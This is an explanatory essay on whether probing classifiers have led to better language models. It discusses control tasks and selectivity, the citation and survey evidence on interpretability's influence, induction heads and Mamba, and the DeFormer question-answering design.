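# Has Probing Improved Language Models? The Documented Successes and Why They Are Few

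## What a probe is, and what would count as improving a model with one

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to see what information they hold. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers in natural language processing began using probes around 2015, first on fixed word vectors, then on translation systems and models of whole sentences, and probing has since become one of the most common ways to study what a language model has learned. It also raised the hope that engineers could build better models by learning where a model holds a piece of information, or that the model lacks it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the method critically and found few cases in which probing had led to a better model.

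### Layers, representations and the probe

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or following words from the text around them. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector and mixes in information from other tokens. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's output. A token's vector at a given layer is the model's representation of the token at that layer.

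*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes at every layer of 25 models, ranging from BERT Base, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), to Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters. Each representation is a vector with hundreds or thousands of unlabeled entries, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it records that its word is, say, a verb.

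A probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal representations. In Belinkov's notation, f is the model under study, which maps an input x to an output ŷ, and f_l(x) is the representation of x at layer l. The researcher picks a property z, collects inputs labeled for it, freezes f, runs every input through it and saves f_l(x). The researcher then trains the probe, g, to predict the property from f_l(x), writing the prediction as ẑ, and scores g on held-out examples.

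For example, a probe g might predict a word's part of speech. The word "record" is a verb in "they will record a song" and a noun in "the record sold well". The probe receives only the vector for "record" at layer l and must output the right tag. The spelling is the same in both sentences, so if g tags such words correctly across thousands of sentences, the vectors at that layer must differ according to the word's grammatical role.

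Belinkov writes the resulting score as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), where D_O is the data on which the model f learned its own task and D_P is the labelled data for the probe g. The score therefore depends on the probe and both datasets as well as on the model.

### Baselines, control tasks and selectivity

Whether a probe's score of 87.8, Belinkov's example, is high depends on how other methods score on the same task. Researchers therefore compare the probe with baselines, which serve as lower reference points. These include always guessing the most common label, or training the same probe on word vectors that ignore context or on a copy of the network with random weights. Researchers also compare the probe with upper reference points, which Belinkov calls skylines, such as human performance or a system trained only for the property being probed.

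The random-weights baseline is strong. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account, for 45 part-of-speech tags. They used a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries per tag and picks the tag with the largest sum. It reached 97.2% accuracy on the first of those layers. When they replaced the context layers with an untrained network that ran on ELMo's ordinary word vectors, the same kind of probe reached 96.3%.

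Most English words nearly always take the same part-of-speech tag. If a probe can recover from a vector which word it represents, it can therefore tag most words correctly by learning a lookup table from words to tags, even if the representation contains no grammar. Hewitt and Liang argue more generally that if a representation loses nothing of the input, an expressive enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy may then reflect the probe's own learning and very little about the model.

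Their remedy was the control task. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random and kept it fixed, so that "record" might be an adverb in every sentence and "song" a preposition. The control task has the same inputs and the same possible outputs as real tagging, but its labels are arbitrary, and a probe can do well on it only by memorising which word has which label. They trained an identical probe on the control task and subtracted:

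selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For the linear probe this gives 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. For a non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units (labelled MLP-1), it gives 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The non-linear probe is slightly more accurate, but it can learn meaningless control labels almost as well as it learns grammar, so its 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. The table shows these two results and three more of theirs. The control figures in the last two rows were calculated by subtraction.

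| Probe and representation | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP-1, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1 with 10 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained context layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and more than tripled selectivity. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit the complexity of probes, did not improve selectivity. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the selectivity of MLP-1 from 4.5 to 4.1. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, MLP-1 scored higher on the random labels than on the real ones (93.0 against 92.3).

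The fourth row matters most for anyone who wants to act on a probe. Layer 1 of ELMo beats layer 2 at part-of-speech tagging by 0.6 points in accuracy, but layer 2 beats layer 1 by 5.4 points in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from layer 1, which is closer to the raw word vectors. An engineer using a probe to decide which layer to build on would choose layer 1 based on accuracy and layer 2 based on selectivity.

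Selectivity does not cleanly separate the model's contribution from the probe's. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. It reports that control accuracy fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one, so the representation matters too. In the table above, one kind of linear probe also scores anywhere from 65.2 to 75.7 on random labels, depending on the representation it is trained on. This fits Hewitt and Liang's preferred view of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill.

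Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) tries a similar control with multiple-choice questions about images, giving each question a random answer letter and measuring the probe's accuracy on those letters. The probe of the hidden state from which the model decodes its answer is more than 25 points selective. This figure does not mean the same thing as the similar one for the linear probe on ELMo, where words recur between training and test sentences and a probe can memorise their random tags. Nothing in training could reveal the random letter of a question that appears only in the test set, so the control score should be near chance, and subtracting it does little more than comparing the probe with guessing.

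*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still gives the 2019 selectivity formula as the check on a probe's accuracy. Li and Subramani applied it across their 25 models and also found linear probes more selective than non-linear ones. Their probes for inflection (plural, past tense and so on) had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1. Their probes for a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", were 80 to 100% accurate in the early layers, but their selectivity was close to zero. One likely reason is that a given word form nearly always has the same base form, so a probe can memorize the answers to the real task as it does for the control task. Even high selectivity does not show that the model uses the property the probe recovers.

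### What Alain and Bengio wanted

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes for image networks in 2016 and wanted them to be useful to people building networks. In an early version of their abstract, they promised "direct consequences on the design of such models". They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a network and trained it on the network's own task of classifying images, so that its error showed how far the network had got by that layer. In their diagrams they marked each probe with the symbol for a diode, which lets current flow in only one direction, because the probe received signals from the network but sent no corrections back. In the image classifiers Inception v3 and ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily from layer to layer.

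They also proposed using probes to catch faults during training, and built a faulty network to demonstrate this. It had 128 layers of 128 units each, far more than it needed to recognise handwritten digits, and would not normally train at all. It did train once they added a skip connection, a shortcut that carried the input past the first half of the layers. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, looked normal. Probes at different depths showed that the first 64 layers held no useful signal. Their weights were not zero, but the network had learned to bypass them.

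The probes revealed a real problem that the loss alone would have hidden. But the researchers had built that problem into the network on purpose, and they did not repair the network and compare the results. A later version of the abstract dropped the sentence about design and instead referred to better intuition about models and diagnosing potential problems. The conclusion still mentioned design, but only as a hope that the work would guide the intuition of people who build networks.

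### The ways a probe could help

The most ambitious kind of help is a change to a model's design, meaning its architecture, training objective or training data. Belinkov's examples include a question-answering model whose lower layers process the question and the passage separately (architecture), and a speech recogniser with phonetic supervision added at intermediate layers (training objective). Examples involving training data are the hardest to find, though *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes close. Its probes, on small models, imitate the quality judgements of a far larger one, and it recommends the versions with only two possible verdicts as reliable data filters. With more than two verdicts, the probes scored only about 50 to 60%. Agreement with a large model does not by itself show that training on the filtered data would produce a better model.

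A probe can also help someone choose among existing models or layers. Belinkov mentions picking a translation model for a particular language, and the ELMo figures show the same idea applied to layers. Choosing this way doesn't improve any model, though it may improve the system built from the chosen parts.

Finally, a probe can be a working part of a system that uses a language model. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), probes classify text from the hidden states of a model that is already running, and can stop the model when they detect harmful content. Because the probe itself is put to use, whether its accuracy comes from the representation or from its own learning matters less than whether it keeps working on inputs unlike its training data. According to the paper, such probes may fail silently on new categories of harm.

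### Four tests of a success

Belinkov speaks of successful examples without fixing what success requires, and his verbs are mild: a probing result "motivated" a design, or "partly motivated" it. That standard lets in a good deal. Four stricter tests apply to design changes and, with "choice" or "use" in place of "change", to the other kinds of help:

1. The probing result came before the change. A result that arrives afterwards can explain a design but cannot have led to it.
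2. The result determined which change the designers made. Almost any finding can motivate some change, including one that they would have tried anyway.
3. The change beat an alternative that someone found without probing. Trial and error also improves models, so a gain over the untouched model is not enough.
4. The gain held in later and larger models. A bigger model with more data may no longer have the weakness that the change repaired.

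Image networks, where Alain and Bengio began, provide a test case. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, started from the observation that when pictures are only 32 pixels wide, probe accuracy in VGG16, a standard image classifier, stops rising from about the eighth layer. They traced this to the receptive field, the patch of the picture that can influence a unit. It grows with depth, and once a layer's input covers the whole picture, that layer has nothing new to combine. They cut all such layers from several architectures, put a simple output layer in their place and trained each network ten times. Average test accuracy rose in every case, and the networks had fewer parameters and needed less computation. In a separate experiment, they slowed the growth of the receptive field by removing two early downsampling layers from ResNet18. Accuracy rose from 84.61%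 to 91.95%, but computation per image rose fourteenfold.

The case passes the first test, since earlier measurements with probes had shown the idle layers. It is doubtful on the second, because although probes drew attention to the problem and confirmed the answer, the rule for where to cut needs only the image size and the dimensions of the layers, so an engineer can apply it before training anything. It fails the third, because Richter and colleagues compared their networks with the unmodified originals and not with networks whose depth had been found by ordinary search, which the rule was meant to replace. On the fourth, *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (2022) again reports that removing such layers does not reduce accuracy, but only for image classifiers of the same convolutional family. The rule has no obvious counterpart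 in today's language models, where attention gives a token access to distant parts of the text from the first layer.

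## Whether findings about models reach the people who build them

### Belinkov's short list

At the end of his review, Belinkov asked what probing classifiers are good for. One might hope, he wrote, that they would suggest ways to improve a model or suit it better to some task. His verdict took one line: "Presently, there are few such successful examples." He gave four, three of them already mentioned:

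- the question-answering model with separate lower layers;
- a cheaper way to reuse a trained language model on new tasks, which followed an analysis of redundancy inside such models;
- the speech recogniser with phonetic supervision;
- the choice of a translation model for a particular language.

Only the first of the four examples changes the architecture of a language model. The second changes how engineers reuse a finished model, the third concerns speech recognition, and the fourth changes no model. For the first two, Belinkov adds that the evidence came from probing classifiers "and other methods", so probing deserves only part of the credit.

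Belinkov's account of probing's limits helps explain why the list of successes is short. Because researchers pick the property in advance, probing is in practice limited to properties for which labelled data exist, often only in English. People who build models want to know what is holding a model back, and that may be something no linguist has labelled. It is also unclear how far a probing result extends beyond the model it came from. The models that researchers compare have usually learned from different data, so a gap in their probing scores may come from the data and not the architecture. Belinkov wanted experiments that train different architectures on the same data, and he reported a shortage of them. Without such experiments, a probing score describes one trained model, which is little help to someone choosing between architectures.

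Other critics have made the same complaint about interpretability and analysis research, the wider field that includes probing and aims mainly to understand models. They argue that few of its findings are actionable, so it has little effect on how people design new models. Defenders reply that the field has an indirect influence, because ideas about how models work shape the methods researchers propose later. They say a search for models redesigned after a particular finding will therefore miss most of the effect. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this influence in *From Insights to Actions*, and both sides can cite their numbers.

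### The citation record

The study started from 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading conferences in natural language processing. Adding the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them produced a graph of 185,384 papers. The conferences sort submissions into tracks by topic, and 477 of the original papers were in the interpretability and analysis track. For papers from elsewhere, a classifier guessed the track from the title and abstract. In a manual check of 556 papers, the classifier never wrongly assigned a paper to interpretability, but it recognised only 42% of the papers that belonged there, so the study's counts of interpretability papers are probably too low.

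Interpretability research does well by citation count. A randomly chosen interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper from the same year. Only the tracks on ethics and large language models did better than interpretability by this measure. Most of the citations came from outside the field. In the part of the citation graph where the conferences' own track labels were available, 846 of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers (37.1%) came from other interpretability papers. Interpretability work made up 11.2% of references in the large language models track and 1.3% in the sentiment analysis track.

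Other papers cited influential interpretability work most often as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results, whereas they cited the most popular papers outside the field mainly for their methods. A team can cite a probing study as background without changing the model it planned to build.

Mosbach and colleagues examined how the ten most cited interpretability papers influenced work outside the field. They collected the 456 outside papers that Semantic Scholar, an academic search service, marked as highly influenced by at least one of the ten. Two of the researchers coded the papers' themes from their titles and abstracts. Over 33% of the papers proposed new methods, which the researchers present as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability does not influence modelling improvements. Some of these methods built on an analysis of how the examples in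 a prompt affect a model's answers.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 32% of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability also proposed a new method. A third may therefore be close to the usual rate for influential work in the field. Other new methods in the group aimed to reduce bias in models and cited datasets that measure stereotypes. These datasets count as interpretability here because the definition includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how models behave. A dataset that exposes a bias can prompt someone to fix it, but building one doesn't require looking inside a model.

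The critics' best number comes from those same 50 papers, which include the pretrained model BART and prefix-tuning, an efficient way of adapting a model to a task. Semantic Scholar marked 28 of the 50 as not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that work of this rank acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. The other 22 were highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper, a respectable share for a field that critics accuse of having no effect. But the label describes how one paper cites another, so it doesn't show whether the influence reached the design of the model or only its evaluation.

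### What 138 researchers answered

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who did not work on interpretability. Nearly all respondents (133) considered interpretability research important. Asked why, 90% chose understanding what models can and cannot do, and 50% chose improving models' capabilities.

Respondents' answers about their own work give the indirect view its best support. Of the respondents outside the field, 60% said that interpretability gave them research ideas and 65% said that it changed their picture of what models can do. Only nine people in the whole sample reported no influence. Such influence would leave little trace in a list like Belinkov's, because methods sections rarely mention that an earlier probing paper changed how the researchers think about transformers (the type of network behind most current language models).

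Most respondents to a survey by Mosbach and colleagues agreed that progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without findings from interpretability research, but not that it would have been impossible. Those who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its effect lower than the others did. They may know the field better, or they may be judging its average paper while outsiders judge the few famous ones. Mosbach and colleagues leave both explanations open.

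Respondents also rated how much interpretability matters to five other areas of research. For work on bias, 72% called it very important, and for work on reasoning, 63% did. Engineering for large language models came last, with 31% calling interpretability unimportant and 47% somewhat important. This is the closest the survey comes to asking about model design, but the match is loose. An earlier question described the engineering of large models as distributed training, hardware setups, training dynamics and unstable optimisation. Respondents who had that description in mind were thinking more about how to run a training cluster than about which architecture to train.

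Some respondents who did not find the field useful thought that a good model needed only scale and performance, and that interpretability helps people understand models but not build them. One respondent objected that the questions were about whether interpretability helps at all, not whether it is the best use of limited time and money. The survey has no question that compares interpretability with other uses of the same effort.

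None of these numbers covers probing alone. Probing was a theme in seven (24%) of the 29 papers that respondents named more than once as an influence on their work, and in eight (16%) of the 50 most cited interpretability papers. The conference papers at the centre of the graph end in 2023. The analysis also leaves out the big machine learning conferences and the blogs and forums where much work on the inner mechanisms of models first appears. Among the respondents, 41% were doctoral students, 27 were industry researchers, and only one was a practitioner who did not do research.

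### A stricter definition of use

Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, who both worked on that study, returned to the problem with ten others in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., May 2026). They accept that much interpretability research has had little practical effect and propose judging the field by what its findings let people do. They call work actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They define an action as a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. That last condition is much stricter than Belinkov's "motivated", and it rules out findings that merely accompany a change.

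One framework places research on models along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action to take, from a vague remark that a finding could inform safety research to instructions an engineer could follow. Validation is how well anyone has tested that the action helps. A typical probing paper, which reports the layer where a property is easiest to recover and expresses the hope that this will be useful to designers, would score low on both.

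A finding that scores low at first can still prove useful later. Orgad and colleagues give the example of Geva and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that the feed-forward layers of a transformer, which process each token separately, work like a memory in which certain patterns call up certain content. The proposal recommended no action, but it later contributed to model-editing methods, which correct a stored fact by changing a few weights without retraining and score high on both dimensions. It did so through other people's papers, much as the defenders of indirect influence describe. Still, Orgad and colleagues concede that successful cases make up a relatively small part of the literature.

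Editing repairs a finished model. For the design of new ones, they cite the induction head, a mechanism that researchers found inside transformers. They say it directly influenced the design of Mamba, a language model architecture from 2023. If so, this would be the most consequential case of a finding about a model's internals changing how people build new models.

### From induction heads to Mamba

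A transformer layer contains several attention heads, each of which determines how much every token draws on each earlier one. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word. This takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer records, in each token's vector, which token came before it. The induction head can then find the token that followed the first "Ada" and copy it.

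Olsson and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, connected this mechanism to in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as the text before them grows longer. They measured it as the model's loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), induction heads appear abruptly during training.

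The evidence that models use induction heads comes from interventions. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head in three models to zero, then tested whether the models could still learn to predict artificial sequences from context. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the model with 3 billion did somewhat better than chance but far worse than before. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm. None of this work required training a classifier on a model's representations, so any contribution induction heads made to Mamba was not a success for probing.

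Mamba is a state-space model. A transformer can look back at every earlier token, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. A state-space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, its state, and updates it at each token. This takes much less computation on long texts, but before 2022 such models did clearly worse than transformers at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested small models on two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In the induction head task, the model sees a marker followed by some token, then many other tokens, then the marker again, and must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. Associative recall is similar but has several pairs of keys and values to remember. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* cites Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the ability to solve variants of these tasks accounts for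 most in-context learning in transformers.

Two existing state-space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, failed at the tasks. From this Fu and colleagues concluded that such models lacked two abilities: remembering a token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens across a sequence. They built a new layer, H3, to supply both. It turns each token into three signals, Q, K and V, and computes

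Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and each SSM is a small state-space model. Suppose that the key "a" comes just before the value 3, and that "a" appears again at the end. The shift model holds on to the previous token, so "a" is still available when the layer reads 3. The first multiplication lets 3 through because the token before it was "a". The diagonal model then stores 3 for the rest of the sequence, and the second multiplication releases it only when the current token is "a". The table gives the results. The perplexity figures come from larger models, with 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, trained on web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

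| Model | Induction head task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer (attention) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

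H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer, and the finding about induction heads seems to have shaped its design, because each part of the layer addresses a failure that the tasks exposed. But two results in the table weaken the case for crediting that finding. Gated State Spaces did far worse than S4D on the induction head task but predicted web text slightly better, so the task was at best a rough guide to language modelling. And when the researchers put two ordinary attention layers into each model, Gated State Spaces came within 0.2 points of H3's perplexity. Adding this attention, which anyone could have tried without having heard of induction heads, lowered the perplexity of Gated State Spaces by 4.2 points, while H3 without attention was only 3.0 points better than Gated State Spaces. Fu and colleagues later trained H3 models with some attention layers at up to 2.7 billion parameters,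 and these had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size.

A year later Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, took a different route to the same goal. A state-space model updates its state by the rule

h_t = Ā h_(t−1) + B̄ x_t

where h_t is the state after token t and x_t is that token's vector. Ā sets how much of the old state survives, and B̄ sets how much of the new token enters. Both depend on a step size Δ (Ā, for instance, is the exponential of Δ times a learned matrix A). Earlier models of this family fixed these quantities once training was over, so they treated every token alike. Gu and Dao made Δ and B, along with the matrix C that reads the state out, depend on the current token. When Δ is close to zero, Ā is close to the identity matrix and B̄ close to zero, so the state passes on almost unchanged and the model in effect ignores the token. They call this selection.

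The Mamba paper gives a more modest account of where selection came from than Orgad and colleagues do. It credits "intuition" from artificial tasks such as selective copying and induction heads. In selective copying, which the paper adapted from a 2016 memory test, a model must remember certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. The formula for Δ came from a connection to the gates of recurrent networks, an older kind of model that also reads text one token at a time. Earlier work had already let Δ vary over time, and the paper cites an example from 2020, before the work on induction heads that Orgad and colleagues cite. Speed had been the obstacle, because selection gives up the fixed parameters that let a computer process a whole text in parallel during training. Much of what was new in Mamba is an algorithm that makes the selective version fast on graphics processors.

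Induction heads therefore gave Gu and Dao a reason to want selection and a way to test for it, but the mechanism itself had other sources. "Directly influencing" overstates the connection, though the influence is documented in print and came before the design. The design did well at the sizes they tried, where a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. The induction head task is also still in use. *Geometric SSM* (2025) compares its own rival design with Mamba's mechanism on the same task and on a harder version, where the trigger is a sequence of tokens instead of one.

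Induction heads were probably useful to designers because they were described precisely enough to yield a pass-or-fail test for new layers. Probing results can seldom be turned into such a test. If a probe recovers verb tense best from layer 4, it is hard to say what a new architecture would have to do differently, or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

### Incentives

Orgad and colleagues attribute much of the weak connection between interpretability research and model building to incentives. Conferences accept interpretability papers for novel methods without requiring an application, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Interpretability also has no agreed measure of success, whereas new methods elsewhere in machine learning have to beat others on established benchmarks. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions were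 flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. The workshop presumably attracted the people who care most about practical use, so the share elsewhere may well be higher.

A probe takes little compute to train, and a study that maps a property across layers can be published as it stands. Testing whether the map helps anyone build a better model would require training new models designed with it and comparison models designed without it. That takes far more compute and may end in a null result.

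But this argument isn't based on measurement, and Orgad and colleagues themselves report evidence for another explanation, that interpretability methods may be less effective than the alternatives. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of methods for steering what a language model writes, showed that prompting and fine-tuning often work better. If the same holds for model design, better incentives would produce more attempts but not many more successes. We can't settle this from the published record, because researchers who tried and failed to improve a model using a probing result had little reason to write it up.

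The other barriers they describe matter less for design. Interpretability methods require specialised software and close knowledge of a model's internals, and most need access to its weights, which the companies behind the most capable models often keep private. This shuts out academics and many of the engineers who deploy models, but not the people who design them, who have the weights and every activation. Secrecy does limit what outside researchers can study. They have to probe smaller, open models without knowing whether the results carry over to commercially important ones.

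Some researchers believe that AI safety is the only goal worth pursuing with interpretability, and regard better performance as a "dual use" problem, a side effect that could do harm. They may choose not to improve models even when they understand them well enough to do so.

### Curiosity or usefulness

If incentives are the problem, the obvious remedy is to reward usefulness, and interpretability researchers were already debating that in December 2025. Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the internal workings of neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and was now trying to solve specific problems on the way to safe artificial general intelligence. The team asks researchers to tie each project to a "North Star", a meaningful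 intermediate goal, and to a proxy task that gives measurable feedback, such as working out the hidden goal of a model deliberately trained to have one. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave two reasons for the change: researchers fool themselves very easily, and even a true insight may not be useful.

David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, responded at a workshop a few days later. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, told a story about Venetian glassmaking. According to Orgad and colleagues, he holds that research should follow curiosity because nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to usable findings. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar point by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to forecast how their work would change the world.

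The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Nanda's team accepts exploratory projects if researchers limit the time spent on them and check the outcome on a proxy task, and Orgad and colleagues say that not all work has to be useful at once. They still disagree about whether a finding should have to prove useful on a task so early. The history of induction heads partly supports each side. Olsson and colleagues were trying to understand how transformers learn from context, not to design a better state-space model, which is Bau's point. But the finding became useful to designers only after Fu and colleagues turned it into a scored task, which is close to what Nanda recommends.

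*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists probing with prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning among the simple methods to try before inventing anything complicated. In 2025, while discussing ways to gain confidence that a system is safe, Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective. A probe can be useful for checking safety even if it never leads anyone to design a better model.

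## Architecture and efficiency changes that followed probing results

DeFormer (short for "decomposed transformer"), the question-answering model on Belinkov's list, is the strongest evidence that a probing result can direct the design of a language model. Cao, Trivedi and colleagues (2020) designed it to speed up models that answer questions about a passage of text. BERT and similar models take the question and the passage as one text, and every token attends to every other token in every layer, so the vectors for the passage depend on the question. If a thousand people ask different questions about one passage, the model has to process that passage a thousand times. DeFormer avoids most of this repetition by keeping the question out of the lower layers.

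### From a finding about layers to a split model

Earlier studies of BERT had suggested that this might work. They found that the lower layers mostly process local features, such as parts of speech and syntax, while the upper layers process features that span more text, such as which words refer to the same person. One of these studies, by Ian Tenney and colleagues in 2019, trained probes on BERT's layers. But the question could still alter the passage vectors in a layer that specialises in syntax, so the probing result doesn't settle whether the question can be left out.

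Cao and colleagues measured that dependence directly. They paired each of 100 passages with five different questions and ran every pair through a BERT model trained for question answering. At each layer, they computed the average cosine distance between the passage's five representations and their midpoint. The distances were small in the lower layers and grew towards the top, so the question had little effect on how the early layers represented the passage. This measurement used no probe and is much more relevant to the design than the probing result.

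The design follows from it in one step. Let A⁰ be the input vectors for the question, B⁰ those for the passage, and L₁:ₙ the model's n layers applied in order. A standard model computes

[Aⁿ; Bⁿ] = L₁:ₙ([A⁰; B⁰])

where the semicolon joins the two texts into one. DeFormer picks a layer k and computes

[Aⁿ; Bⁿ] = L₍ₖ₊₁₎:ₙ([L₁:ₖ(A⁰); L₁:ₖ(B⁰)])

DeFormer processes the question and passage separately in the first k layers and together in the remaining layers. The passage's representation after layer k, L₁:ₖ(B⁰), doesn't depend on the question, so a server can compute it in advance, store it and load it when a question arrives. DeFormer starts from the original model's weights, so engineers can fine-tune it for a task without repeating pretraining.

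Suppose a question has 20 tokens, a passage has 300, and nine of BERT's twelve layers are split. The computation attention requires depends on how many pairs of tokens a layer compares.

| Model | Pairs in the lower nine layers | Pairs in the upper three layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 9 × 320² = 921,600 | 3 × 320² = 307,200 | 1,228,800 |
| Split, passage not stored | 9 × (20² + 300²) = 813,600 | 307,200 | 1,120,800 |
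| Split, passage stored | 9 × 20² = 3,600 | 307,200 | 310,800 |

Storing the passage cuts the number of token pairs to about a quarter, while the split alone cuts it by less than a tenth. The speedup can't exceed four times, because three of the twelve layers still process the full input. Cao and colleagues measured a speedup of 3.2 times on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, with inputs averaging 320 tokens. Part of the gap probably comes from work that grows with the number of tokens rather than pairs, such as the feed-forward layers. Counting each token once per layer, the example takes 3,840 steps in the standard model and 1,140 in DeFormer, a ratio of 3.4.

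Keeping the question out of the lower layers loses some information. To recover it, Cao and colleagues added two auxiliary losses, which train DeFormer to imitate the original, unsplit model:

L_kd = D_KL(P_A ‖ P_B)

L_lrs = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖vⱼⁱ − uⱼⁱ‖²

The knowledge distillation loss, L_kd, measures how far DeFormer's probabilities for the possible answers are from the original model's. The layerwise similarity loss, L_lrs, adds up the squared distances between the two models' vectors for each token in each upper layer. The total loss is γL_ts + αL_kd + βL_lrs, where L_ts is the ordinary loss on the task. An automatic search over 50 rounds set the three weights.

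SQuAD scores are F1, which measures how much the predicted answer overlaps with the correct one. The other scores in the table are accuracies on reading comprehension (RACE), yes/no questions (BoolQ), and two sentence-pair tasks (MNLI and QQP).

| Model and task | Original | DeFormer | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SQuAD | 88.5 | 87.1 | 3.2× |
| BERT-base, RACE | 66.3 | 64.5 | 3.4× |
| BERT-base, BoolQ | 77.8 | 76.8 | 3.5× |
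| XLNet-base, SQuAD | 91.6 | 90.4 | 2.7× |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.4 | 82.6 | 2.2× |
| BERT-base, QQP | 90.5 | 90.3 | 2.0× |

Splitting the model also cut the average time per SQuAD question on real hardware, from 0.22 to 0.07 seconds on a graphics processor and from 10.2 to 3.28 seconds on a phone. A split version of the larger BERT model scored higher than the ordinary small model (90.8 against 88.5) and used fewer operations (47.7 billion against 58.4 billion). Cao and colleagues describe the split large model as 1.6 times faster than the small one, but their operation counts give a ratio of only 1.2. The 1.6 figure matches the ratio of memory use.

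### How much of DeFormer the probing result decided

The probing result came before the change, as the first of the four tests requires, but it is much harder to argue that the result determined the change. Probing studies describe a gradual shift from local to wider matters and don't identify a layer at which to cut. Cao and colleagues treat the number of split layers, k, as a hyper-parameter, which engineers choose by experiment. When they split at different layers without the auxiliary losses, the drop in F1 was negligible up to layer 3 of the small model and layer 13 of the large one. After that the drop grew slowly, then steeply in the last layers. They used nine split layers for BERT and eight for XLNet, a similar model, which puts the cut well above the point where the loss was negligible. Someone unaware of the probing result could have run the same experiment and chosen the same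 k.

Processing the two texts separately was not new either. Cao and colleagues point out that earlier question-answering networks such as BiDAF and QANet were already designed to do this. The new step was to apply it to a large pretrained transformer at the fine-tuning stage. The findings about layers gave a reason to try this, because they suggested that the model would still work after the change.

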